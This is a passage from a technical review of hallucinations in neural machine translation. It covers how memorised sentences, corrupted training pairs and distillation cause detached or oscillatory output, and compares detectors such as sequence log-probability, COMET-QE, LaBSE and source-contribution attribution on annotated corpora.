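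The size of the difference depends on how $M$ measures a match. The figures of 51 and 1 come from chrF, which counts shared character sequences. BLEU gave 42 and 2. Counting only exact matches with the human translation gave 8 and 4, which is weak evidence with 100 sentences in each group. Raunak and colleagues attribute this smaller difference to the coarseness of exact matching, which is plausible because a model can memorise most of a translation without reproducing all of it.

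A bigger concern is that memorised sentences are unusual in other ways. One of the most memorised examples was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the training data translates as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Others were strings of arithmetic or repeated commands. An extra word changes a larger part of a short and repetitive sentence, so these sentences may be fragile partly because of their form. Raunak and colleagues did not compare memorised sentences with random ones of similar length and style.

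The result still matters for a shift detector, because every source sentence came from the training data and the added words were among the most common in it. Checks on the input's topic or vocabulary would probably find nothing unusual. Raunak and colleagues also leave open how memorised sentences relate to text from other domains. In both cases, the model may have learned from too few similar sentences to handle a change.

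### Corrupted training pairs

Large training sets come mostly from the web, and the software that pairs sentences that seem to be translations of each other sometimes makes mistakes. To find out what such errors do, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 pairs from TED talks, so that about 12% of the data was corrupt. They took the mismatched sentences from a larger, separate collection, arranged them in four patterns, and trained a new model on each.

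They then gave each model 21 source sentences from that larger collection and checked the translations by hand. In the two patterns with repeated sources, these were the same 21 sentences that the model had seen with wrong translations. In the other two, the test sources were new to the model. The results, converted from percentages into numbers of sentences, were:

| Mismatched pairs in training | German to English | English to German |
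|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 different sources, 21,000 different targets | 7 detached | 3 detached |
| 21,000 different sources, 21 targets repeated | 8 detached, 1 oscillatory | 2 detached |
| 21 sources repeated, 21,000 different targets | 16 oscillatory | 10 oscillatory |
| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | wrong translations memorised | wrong translations memorised |

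Pairing different sources with repeated targets therefore led to detached output, and pairing repeated sources with varying targets led to oscillatory output. In the third row of the table, all eight detached translations into English were exact copies of sentences from the training data. One translated a remark about an unpleasant situation that should not recur as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". Annotators later found that few naturally occurring detached outputs are such copies, so repeated targets are probably not the usual cause.

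Raunak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pairing one repeated source with many targets makes the decoder unstable, and that pairing one repeated target with many sources teaches the encoder to treat different sentences alike. The idea of a best blind guess also fits the oscillatory case. A model trained on a thousand unrelated translations of one sentence can do no better than predict words common in all of them, and a string of common words easily becomes repetitive.

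With only 21 sentences, the difference between 7 and 8 detached outputs is not meaningful. The contrast with the clean model is more informative. That model was also trained only on TED talks, so the sentences came from a collection it had never seen, yet it hallucinated on none of them. A true rate of 10% could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample, but the move to a new collection was clearly not enough to produce the failures in the other rows.

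The corrupted models had trained on thousands of sentences from the collection that supplied the test, so in one respect the test was closer to their training data than to the clean model's. They failed because they had learned the wrong response to that kind of text. A detector that measured only how unfamiliar an input was might miss this failure, while a detachment detector would probably flag it.

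Ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault. On the standard TED test set, the clean German–English model scored 33.65 BLEU, and the four corrupted ones scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

### How one model passes the fault to another

Translation models often learn from the output of other models. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs. In knowledge distillation, a large "teacher" model translates the training sources, and a smaller "student" model learns from those translations. Raunak and colleagues used their corrupted models for both tasks and counted the suspect pairs in the resulting data. Their program flagged a pair if the source and output matched unusually badly in meaning and the output either was repetitive or had also been produced for another source.

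When models back-translated a million English sentences into German, the model trained on repeated targets produced 7,280 suspect pairs. The model trained on entirely different mismatches produced 5,009, and the two trained on repeated sources produced 3 and 12. There is no figure for a clean model. In distillation, the original training data contained 41 suspect pairs, the data generated by a clean teacher contained 120, and the data generated by the teacher trained on repeated targets contained 688. Even the clean teacher therefore roughly tripled the count, although from a very low base. The program that counted suspect pairs missed many oscillatory outputs.

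That experiment examined only the generated data. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) also trained students, in five translation directions with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the original data. As a sign of detachment, they counted source sentences whose translation appeared at least five times in the model's output.

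By this count, students produced about 14% more detached outputs than the comparison models. They also produced 31% more oscillatory outputs on average, but the increase varied widely, and there was none for Polish to English. These are relative increases in rare failures. The students still produced fewer detached outputs than their teachers and translated better overall than the comparison models.

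Dankers and Raunak also looked for training examples in which a model could produce the full translation from at most three quarters of the source. One student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" from a Polish phrase whose words for football had been cut off. In such cases the missing words came from the training data, since the shortened source did not contain them. Among the training translations that models reproduced exactly, the share they could also produce from a shortened source was 57% higher for students than for the comparison models.

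Better training data can reduce the fault. When Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teachers on 500,000 examples that the teachers already translated confidently and almost exactly, the students' oscillatory outputs fell by 59%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples did not help. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that giving students several teacher translations of each sentence, instead of one, also reduced hallucinations in most language pairs. The exception was English to Bambara, where the teacher was particularly poor and the extra translations made hallucinations worse.

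### Where in the network the source is lost

The experiments so far show which changes lead to detachment, but not which part of the network fails. To investigate this, Yan and colleagues froze their news translator and trained a small add-on to predict translated words from the numbers each layer produces. If the add-on does well at some layer, that layer contains the information needed for translation.

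At the embedding layer, where each token first becomes a list of numbers, the add-on got 39.0% of words right on all the TED sentences and 28.6% on the sentences flagged as hallucinated. At the top of the encoder, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%. Most of the gap was therefore present before the encoder had combined the words into a sentence, which is consistent with the model having learned poor representations of some words.

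Yan and colleagues tested the effect of removing cross-attention, the part of the decoder that brings in the source. At the fifth of six layers, accuracy was normally 59.0% on all sentences and 47.7% on the flagged ones. Without that layer's cross-attention, accuracy fell to 23.3% and 21.5%, nearly eliminating the difference. When they instead removed the layer's other attention mechanism, which uses the translation so far, the difference stayed at almost 12 points. The flagged sentences were therefore about as easy as the others to continue from earlier words, and the model's difficulty was in using the source.

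These results fit the theory that the source's signal is weak when a translation model detaches, but they don't establish a cause. The program flagged sentences whose translations shared almost no words with the human ones. Some of those human translations may be very free, in which case the add-on would also do badly at predicting their words, whatever the state of the encoder. A stronger test would be to repair the embeddings of the affected words and check whether the detached outputs disappear.

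### What carries over to systems in use

A controlled experiment can show that a factor causes detachment, because the researcher changes little else, but it can't show how often that factor operates in practice. Developers wouldn't knowingly release a general translator trained only on medicine leaflets, and Raunak and colleagues chose the 12% share of corrupt pairs to get a clear effect. Their models had 42 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and they acknowledge that they worked mostly with a small collection to limit the computing required.

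Experiments with larger models have confirmed some of these causes and weakened the evidence for others. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied three models from the M2M family, which translates between 100 languages. The models have between 418 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. The researchers misspelled words, changed capital letters and inserted common tokens in English sentences. None of the models hallucinated in the five languages with the most training data. In the languages with the least, the average hallucination rates were below 0.3%.

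Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues also compared medical text about COVID-19 with text from Wikipedia, using an automatic detector based mainly on how much the source contributed to the output. The medical text did not consistently cause more hallucinations. In the languages with little training data, the largest model's average rate was 0.6% on the medical text and 1.0% on Wikipedia. They suggest that training on billions of sentences from the web already covers most domains. If so, the medical text was not very unfamiliar to the models, and the result does not show that large models handle unfamiliar text well.

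Rare languages had a much greater effect. In translation between English and languages with little training data, the three models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of cases on average, compared with at most 0.025% for the languages with the most data. A few languages account for much of that average, and in half of the translation directions the largest model's rate was about 2% or less. All these rates may be too low because the detector was set to avoid false alarms.

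Bad training data also remained a problem at this scale. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic sentences appeared for many unrelated sources. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found exact matches for such outputs in the web data used to build the training set. Other models in the family often failed to correct one model's detached outputs, though they corrected oscillatory outputs more often. This would be expected if detachment came from the data the models share.

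A distilled model can also hallucinate less than its teacher. SMaLL100, a small student of the largest M2M model, hallucinated in 2.4% of cases in the languages with little data, compared with 11.2% for its teacher. It was trained on equal amounts of text for each language pair, and its decoder had 3 layers, compared with the teacher's 12. The researchers suspect that the weaker decoder had to rely more on the source. Because the two models differed in several ways, the comparison can't show which differences mattered.

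Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, which differ from the models in these experiments in design as well as size. They usually process the source and the translation as one sequence, without a separate encoder or cross-attention. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's failures after small changes to the source were mostly translations into the wrong language, added text and failed attempts. The great majority disappeared when the researchers sampled another answer, so the model could usually translate the sentence. We therefore can't assume that findings about a weak encoder or a wide beam apply to these systems.

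The difference between common and rare languages has lasted into 2026. Bansal and colleagues tested commercial systems on COVID-19 texts with the same content in every language, so the subject matter can't explain differences in the scores. When translating into English, GPT-5.4 scored 75 out of 100 for overlap with a human translation when the source was Spanish and 19 when it was Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Bansal and colleagues take extremely low scores from language models as a sign of hallucination, but they did not count detached outputs for each language, so the scores measure poor quality in general.

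A large translation model may detach little when the topic changes but a lot when the input switches to a language it has rarely seen. Memorised sentences and bad training pairs can also cause detachment on ordinary input, and experiments with artificial amounts of noise can't measure how often this happens.

The translator can also change while its input stays the same. Bansal and colleagues gave Google's service identical Somali sentences in three years. On the same scale, its English translations scored 58 in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 59 in 2026. The researchers do not say how many of the bad translations in 2025 were detached.

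## Human-annotated translations: natural cases and model confidence

People have to read ordinary translations to learn how often detachment happens unprovoked and which signals reveal it in those cases. In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues had people do this for the German–English system that produced the "friendly staff" sentence.

### A corpus of 3,415 translations

They started with 5.8 million sentence pairs from a 2018 translation competition, trained an ordinary transformer with 77 million parameters on a random two thirds, and set the rest aside. Some of the remaining pairs did not match, so they removed the doubtful ones with Bicleaner, a program that estimates whether two sentences are translations of each other. This left about 1.3 million pairs.

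Detached outputs are so rare on such text that a random sample small enough to read would contain almost none. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore used ten detection methods to select translations to read. For each method with a graded score, they took the 250 worst translations and another 250 at random from the worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). Two further methods gave only yes-or-no results. The final selection had 3,415 translations.

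Two professional translators, who had passed a test and attended three hours of training, labelled each one:

| Label | Translations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 |
| Less severe error | 1,073 |
| Oscillatory | 86 |
| Strongly detached | 90 |
| Fully detached | 118 |

Both translators labelled the same 400 translations as a check. They agreed almost perfectly on full detachment (kappa 0.89) and oscillation (0.86), but only moderately on strong detachment (0.45), so its count of 90 is the least certain of the three.

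The last three rows add up to 294 hallucinations, or 9% of the corpus. This overstates the natural rate, because the methods had selected the worst-looking translations. Among all 1.3 million translations, the rate is at least one in 4,400, and it could be higher because nobody read the rest. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the rate would be only about 0.2%, compared with roughly a third of outputs when a medical translation model received other kinds of text.

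The exact count depends on which errors count as hallucinations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), which used the same corpus to test source-contribution scores, lists 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors, so 29 translations changed category.

The 118 fully detached outputs contain only 44 different sentences. Vasileva and Sim found the "friendly staff" sentence 104 times in 380 outputs from the corpus. The outputs came from a real system translating real sentences, although Vasileva and Sim thought the data looked synthetic. The theory of reversion predicts such repetition. Because of the repetition, a detector's score on this corpus depends heavily on how the detector handles a few stock sentences.

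### Confidence and disagreement

Guerreiro and colleagues proposed two detectors based on the model's uncertainty. One is the sequence log-probability, which in symbols is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

The other measures how much the output changes when the network changes slightly. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. If it stays on during translation, each run uses a slightly different network and may produce a different sentence. The score is the average similarity between the original output $y$ and $N$ such alternatives $h_1, \ldots, h_N$:

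$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sim}(h_i, y)$$

Guerreiro and colleagues compared ten alternative translations with the original one using METEOR, a score based on matching words. A low average score means that the alternatives differ from the original. The method assumes that a model with no clearly preferred translation will produce a different one each time.

Both worked well, and sequence log-probability was the best of the methods that need no human translation. It found about as many hallucinations as COMET, a neural quality score that compares the output with a human translation. It also needs almost no extra computation, because the system computes token probabilities anyway, whereas the disagreement score requires ten more translations.

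These rankings don't account for detached outputs that all ten methods missed, because the corpus contains only translations that at least one of the methods had flagged.

### Why the purpose-built methods did worse

Most of the other methods were designed to detect one symptom. One compared the most repeated four-word sequences in the output and the source. All 32 translations it flagged were oscillatory, but it missed the other 54 oscillatory outputs, and it was not meant to find detached ones.

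Another method flagged translations that the system had produced for several different sources. Of the 47 it flagged, only 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. This is surprising for a corpus in which one sentence appears about a hundred times. A possible reason is that the method checked only translations with quality scores in the lowest 1%, which would exclude any stock sentences that scored higher. Counting repeated outputs may therefore be more useful than this result suggests.

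A third method was a language model trained to spot invented words. Its training examples were fluent translations in which another program had replaced a few words, so it had probably never seen a translation that was entirely wrong. Most of the translations it flagged were actually correct, as were most of those flagged by a method based on attention to the source's end marker.

Sequence log-probability probably has an advantage because it does not depend on what the bad output looks like. Its success is still a little unexpected, because a long detached output can score as well as a sound translation, as in the earlier 20-token example. But "The staff were very friendly and helpful" has about eight tokens, including the full stop. With the same probabilities as in that example (0.05 for the first token and 0.8 for each of the others), its average log-probability would be −0.57 instead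 of −0.36, because the uncertain first token makes up more of the sentence. Sequence log-probability may therefore detect short detached outputs better than long ones.

### Two quality checks that failed

COMET-QE, a version of COMET, estimates quality from the source and the output alone, so it could run in live use. It detected ordinary translation errors and oscillatory outputs well but missed almost all the fully detached ones. When Guerreiro and colleagues kept only the hallucinations that both sequence log-probability and COMET-QE had flagged, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that sequence log-probability had flagged.

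They suggest that the training data is the cause. Quality estimators learn mostly from translations that are at least reasonable attempts, so their training includes few fluent sentences about something else. If that is right, the detector failed, as translators do, because it received a kind of input missing from its training.

The other failure came from a threshold used in earlier work on domain shift, which treated a translation as a hallucination if its chrF2 score was below 1%. This score measures how many short character sequences an output shares with the human translation. Only two of the 1.3 million translations scored that low.

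When Guerreiro and colleagues flagged the lowest-scoring 0.4% of translations instead, chrF2 caught fully detached outputs well. The old threshold probably failed because almost any two English sentences share some sequences, such as "the" or "and", so even an unrelated sentence usually scores above 1%. A monitor using that threshold would have reported almost no detachment. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from the distribution of scores on clean, familiar text, where the model performs best. A sample of 10,000 translations gave them nearly the same thresholds as the full set.

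### Repairing the flagged translations

If small changes to the network produce different sentences, some of those sentences might be good translations. To test this, Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that sequence log-probability had flagged in the corpus. For each, they generated ten alternatives with dropout, kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest, and had it annotated the same way as the originals.

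The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Almost all translations that were already correct stayed correct. The "friendly staff" output for the remark about mobile phones became a clumsy but recognisable sentence about phones that can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing".

COMET-QE was good at replacing detached outputs even though it could not find them. Replacing one means choosing among ten translations of the same sentence, which is a different task from ranking translations of different sentences. If several of the ten are good, COMET-QE only has to pick one of those, and it did this better than sequence log-probability.

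The result suggests that most natural hallucinations are accidents. The system could translate these sentences, and a slight change to the network was usually enough to make it do so. A detached output for such a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model could not handle the input.

Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair, which suggests a more lasting fault. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the training data and found that only 4 of the 44 different sentences were exact copies of training translations, but the others contained long passages that occurred often in training. The system seems to have learned stock phrases and combined them, so a search for exact copies would miss most of these outputs.

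A monitor could use this difference by retrying every flagged translation and counting only those that stay detached. These should be more likely to reflect a real weakness, although it could come from the training data as easily as from a new kind of input. The experiment used only familiar text, so it does not show whether retries would also repair detached outputs after a shift. If they did, the count would miss the outputs that signal the shift.

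### Were the sentences unfamiliar to the model?

The annotators compared each output with its source, but nobody measured how far the source was from the training data. The held-out sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences, so there was no overall distribution shift, but individual sentences could still have been unusual. For example, the German sentence about moving into the rooms and marvelling is a list of verbs with no subject. The corpus therefore can't show whether low confidence came from unfamiliar sentences, difficult ones or chance.

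*HalOmi*, the annotated set by Dale and colleagues, hints at a link between detached translations and unusual inputs. Its translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. For 13 of the 18 directions, the researchers supplemented clean test sentences with online comments, which they describe as out-of-domain. Many of the clear failures they show came from untidy inputs, including typos, dates, several sentences run together and very short fragments. For example, the model translated a fragment of a date stamp into a Spanish sentence about a social security bill.

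That output had a sequence log-probability of −2.40, far below the −0.74 of a correct translation of a full sentence. But "Kemet.", an ancient name for Egypt that the model correctly left unchanged, scored −2.76. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that low confidence can accompany unusual input even when the translation is right. Flagging "Kemet." would be a mistake in a search for detached outputs, but might be correct in a search for unfamiliar input.

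Output length also affects average confidence. A one-word output consists only of the uncertain opening, so its average will often be low whatever the quality of the translation. If users began to send shorter messages on familiar subjects, confidence could fall without any loss of accuracy. An operator should compare outputs of similar length before treating the fall as a warning.

### What changed in other languages

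*HalOmi* covers translation in both directions between English and eight other languages, and between Spanish and Yoruba. It has 144 to 197 translations per direction, and 2,865 in total according to *OTTAWA* (2024), a paper on detecting errors by matching words. One professional translator annotated each translation and a second reviewed it. They marked an output word as hallucinated only if they could find no plausible connection to anything in the source, and graded each sentence by how many such words it contained.

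Dale and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a more severe case above a less severe one, a version of AUROC for several grades of severity. The best detectors averaged 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.79 for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Scores dropped most for detectors that relied on a separate model. One that checked whether the source and the translation implied each other fell almost to chance in those three languages, presumably because it was trained on little text in them.

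Sequence log-probability was the most stable of the methods that Guerreiro et al. and other researchers had proposed. The best detector overall was BLASER 2.0-QE, a newer model trained to judge whether sentences in different languages have the same meaning. Even COMET-QE did reasonably well, so its weakness on the German–English corpus may be partly due to the few stock sentences that were very common there.

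The researchers also tested whether detectors perform equally well on hallucinations that someone has deliberately induced. They multiplied the output of NLLB's cross-attention by 0.3, which weakens the source's influence, and annotated the new translations in the same way:

| Detector | Natural cases | Induced cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Source contribution | 0.74 | 0.83 |
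| LaBSE (similarity of meaning) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sequence log-probability performed best on natural cases, but LaBSE and source contribution did better on induced ones. This makes sense for source contribution, because weakening cross-attention reduces the quantity it measures. Detector rankings may therefore not carry over from artificial tests to ordinary use, or from ordinary use to a distribution shift, which could cause detachment in yet another way.

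Confidence is also a poor signal of omissions, for which sequence log-probability scored only 0.56, close to guessing. A translation model that drops half of a warning notice may still give high probabilities to the half it keeps.

*HalOmi* also directly tests the log-ratio, which compares an output's probability with and without its source. To find individual hallucinated words, Dale and colleagues subtracted each token's log-probability given an empty source from its ordinary log-probability. In languages with plenty of data, this difference detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability alone. Ordinary log-probability was most sensitive to the beginnings of words and sentences, as one would expect if a translator is unsure mainly about how to start.

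The annotated sets can't be used to estimate how common detachment is in each language, because their builders deliberately chose suspicious translations. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues used an automatic detector to estimate these rates for the M2M models. The rates were high for languages with little data, and they also depended on the direction of translation. The smallest M2M model hallucinated in an average of 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of translations into English. For pairs that had few or no examples in training, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, the middle-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations.

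Most hallucinations in languages with more data were oscillatory, or repetitive, while detached outputs were more common in languages with little data. An operator who counted only repetitive outputs would therefore miss many failures in the languages where the models were weakest.

### Translators built on language models

When Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, they could not detect detached outputs in the same way because their detector needs access to a model's internals. They based their conclusion that ChatGPT fails differently mainly on its translations of slightly altered sentences. Later work supports this conclusion, but the researchers defined detached outputs so differently that the rates they report are hard to compare.

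Vasileva and Sim examined 4,901 translations from English into Chinese, Japanese and Russian by systems in a 2024 competition. They searched those with very low quality ratings for unwanted additions and found 54, mostly refusals or explanations. One system, when asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, explained that a fraction needs no translation and then offered a version anyway. The 54 cases don't show how often such additions normally occur, because the researchers had kept only very bad and perfect translations.

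They tried to detect such additions by matching each output word to a source word and flagging any run of unmatched words. This method caught all 54 cases, but only 61% of the outputs from the 2022 corpus. Additions of a word or two were harder to detect. On another set of 197 translations, the method found 17 of 22 additions but also raised 59 false alarms. Most of these came from matching errors and differences in phrasing, and only three came from helpful expansions that spelled out something implicit in the source.

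Small models can fail far more often. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 900 English sentences per language. Another language model judged whether the translations were faithful, and empty outputs, refusals and text in the wrong language all counted as hallucinations. The hallucination rate was 19% for Chinese, 29% for Russian, 31% for Japanese and 42% for Arabic.

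Many of these failures seem to happen because the model never starts the task. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into thousands of components and found 45 that were regularly active in translation requests and affected the model in nearly the same way. Doubling the strength of one of them reduced the failure rate for Chinese from 19% to 10%. Switching off a group of them in one layer raised it by 48 percentage points. In such cases the model may have understood the sentence but failed to follow the instruction.

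Larger models make similar mistakes in some languages. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini to translate into Kurmanji Kurdish, and both answered entirely in Sorani, another form of Kurdish. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini produced Kurmanji. A detector of detached outputs would probably miss this failure, since a Sorani translation still depends on the English source. Language identification software could catch it easily.

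Developers have also begun to use detectors in training. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that has a model translate a large amount of text, flags outputs with a score based on BLASER 2.0-QE, and trains the model to avoid similar translations. This should reduce the failures that BLASER can detect, but those that remain may be the ones it misses, so an operator would do better to monitor such a model with a different detector.

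Content unrelated to the source still appears in translations involving languages these models handle poorly. Given a Lingala sentence saying that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China, Gemini wrote that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China. Dinka and Kanuri were difficult for every system that Bansal and colleagues tested, but less so for Google's dedicated translation service than for GPT-5.4. When translating into English, Google's service scored 34 for Dinka and 46 for Kanuri on the same 100-point overlap scale as before, while GPT-5.4 scored 19 and 31.

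## Attribution studies: how much the source contributed

Token probabilities measure how confident a translation model was in a prediction, but not which inputs led to it. Attribution methods trace the prediction back through the network and assign each input token a share of it. A translation model's inputs are the source tokens and the target tokens it has already generated, and the source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' shares. If detached outputs don't depend on the source, their source contribution should be low.

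The log-ratio in the theory section measures something similar by comparing an output's probability with and without its source. Attribution needs only the ordinary input, so it avoids the problem that a blank source is unfamiliar to the model. But it requires researchers to choose rules for dividing credit for the output.

### Dividing the credit for one word

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a method from image recognition called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the chosen token and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing the credit of each unit among the units that fed into it. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ added to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the credit of unit $j$, then, leaving out constant terms, unit $i$ receives

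$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \cdot \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj}, 0)}$$

Units that lowered the score get no credit. The shares at each unit add up to one, so no credit is lost on the way back, and the input tokens' contributions also add up to one.

For example, suppose a translator has read "Die Hexe", has written "The", and now chooses "witch". The score for "witch" is 4, of which unit A supplied 3 and unit B supplied 1. Unit A therefore has 0.75 of the credit and unit B has 0.25:

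| | "Die" | "Hexe" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to unit A | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Share of A's 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Amount added to unit B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of B's 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Contribution to "witch" | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The source contributed 0.80 and the word already written contributed 0.20. In a real translation model, the credit passes down through the decoder, and at each layer cross-attention sends part of it to the encoder, and from there to the source.

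ALTI+, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, uses distances instead. In each attention block, the new list of numbers for a token is a sum of lists, one from each input. ALTI+ treats an input as important if its list is close to the sum. With $v_j$ for the list from input $j$ and $s$ for the sum, the contribution is

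$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\; \|s\|_1 - \|s - v_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|s\|_1 - \|s - v_k\|_1)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the numbers in a list. Suppose "Die" supplies (1, 0), "Hexe" supplies (4, 2) and "The" supplies (1, 2). The sum is (6, 4), with a size of 10, and the three lists are at distances of 9, 4 and 7 from it. Subtracting these from 10 leaves 1, 6 and 3, so the contributions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

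The encoder mixes the source tokens before the decoder uses them. In the German–English model that Ferrando and colleagues studied, only 41% of an encoder output came from the token at the same position. ALTI+ therefore multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the paths. If the encoder's list for "Hexe" is 70% "Hexe" and 30% "Die", and its list for "Die" is half "Hexe" and half "Die", then "Hexe" ends up with 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.47 and "Die" with 0.23. The total source contribution is still 0.70. In deeper decoder layers, the list for "The" already contains some information from the German, so part of its 0.30 would also count toward the source contribution.

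### Induced detachment

Voita and colleagues trained an English–French translator on a million sentence pairs and measured how much the source contributed to the output on 1,000 others. In ordinary translation, the source contributed less as the sentence grew and the model relied more on the words it had already written. They then replaced those words with the opening of an unrelated French sentence. The source contributed much less at every position, even when the unrelated opening was a single token.

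The same test provided more direct evidence about exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich had found that minimum risk training reduced hallucinations, and inferred that translation models rely too much on the words they have already produced. Voita and colleagues measured this reliance and found that, after an unrelated opening, a model with minimum risk training had the highest source contribution of the models they compared. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised source contribution, whereas doing the same to the source words lowered it. Models trained on more data also relied more on the source.

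Ferrando and colleagues inserted a marker for an unknown word at the start of a German–English translation model's output. They kept the cases where this turned a reasonable translation into one that shared almost nothing with the human translation. In those cases, the source contributed little to the model's output.

They also measured the smallest M2M model without disturbing it. Its source contribution was much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. This agrees with Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, who found that the same model hallucinated more often when it translated out of English. But their detector relied mainly on source contribution, so the two findings are not independent.

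Both experiments induced detachment by altering the words already written. The models could have recovered by returning to the source, so the drop in source contribution was not inevitable. Still, natural detachment may begin differently, and a score that detects the induced kind could miss it.

### Source contribution as a detector of natural cases

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* tested ALTI+ on the annotated German–English corpus, averaging the source contribution over all the tokens of each output. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* gives results for each type of hallucination in the same corpus. In the table below, each cell has the AUROC, followed by the false alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the cases:

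| Type | Source contribution | Sequence log-probability | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.98, 2% | 0.96, 5% | 0.99, 0.5% |
| Strongly detached | 0.74, 89% | 0.80, 65% | 0.90, 29% |
| Oscillatory | 0.71, 77% | 0.71, 73% | 0.85, 50% |
| All three | 0.84, 66% | 0.83, 59% | 0.92, 27% |

Source contribution detected fully detached outputs better than sequence log-probability did. When each method caught 90% of these outputs, 67% of the translations that source contribution flagged were fully detached, compared with 31% for sequence log-probability. These percentages apply to a corpus of suspicious translations and would be different in ordinary use.

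Source contribution was much less useful for strong detachment. At a threshold that caught 90% of the cases, it also flagged 89% of the other translations, and a random score would have flagged 90%. One reason is the averaging, which works best when most tokens are detached. The scores of strongly detached outputs also formed two clusters, one similar to full detachment and the other similar to ordinary errors. A threshold low enough to catch the second cluster flags nearly every translation.

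LaBSE was the best detector overall. It is a separate model that converts sentences in many languages into lists of numbers so that their meanings can be compared. It was trained to pick out the true translation of a sentence from several alternatives, which is close to the task of spotting an unrelated translation. LASER, another model for comparing sentences, was trained differently and did worse than sequence log-probability. A model that checks whether the source and the output imply each other did almost as well as LaBSE on this corpus, but in *HalOmi* such a detector failed on languages with little data. An operator who relies on an outside model to reveal a hidden shift has to consider that the model may itself be working outside the conditions it handles well.

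Source contribution can also help repair translations. For each of 200 sentences from the corpus, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* generated alternative translations with dropout and selected the one with the highest source contribution. This raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49%, compared with 54% using COMET-QE for selection and 56% using LaBSE. Selecting by source contribution reduced hallucinations about as much as selecting by COMET-QE, and it required no outside model.

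### The pattern of contributions

A translation model can draw heavily on its source and still produce output detached from it. Suppose a source has two tokens. In a sound translation, they might contribute 0.6 and 0.1 to the first word, then 0.1 and 0.6 to the second. In a detached output, they might contribute 0.6 and 0.1 to both words. The total source contribution to each word is 0.7 in both cases, but in the detached output the model still relies mainly on the first token when it produces the second word.

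Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, compared three possible symptoms of detachment: a low total contribution from the source, reliance on only a few source tokens, and contributions that stay the same from step to step. They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English–Chinese translator and altered the English sentences by deleting characters from some words, changing the capitalization of others, or inserting a random token at the start. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if the original translation was reasonable and the two had almost nothing in common. This gave them 2,200 pairs, each with one sound and one hallucinated translation.

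The total source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinated translations, by about 0.1, rather than lower. The other two symptoms were present: fewer source tokens made a large contribution, and the contributions changed less from step to step. The tokens that contributed were mostly at the beginning of the source.

To measure how static the contributions are, Xu and colleagues divided each output into segments of $k$ tokens and averaged the source contributions within each segment. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the averages of neighbouring segments, which is 1 when two lists of contributions have the same proportions. In the example above, with segments of one token, the similarity is 0.32 for the sound translation and 1 for the detached one.

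They used these measures as inputs to a very small neural network, with fewer than 400 parameters, and trained it on about 1,000 translations of altered sentences. To test it on natural cases, they chose text from outside the translators' usual domain: TED talks for English–Chinese and European Union law for German–English. Three bilingual annotators labelled 408 and 423 translations, most of which the researchers had selected for their poor scores. They found that 111 and 189 were detached. The AUROCs were:

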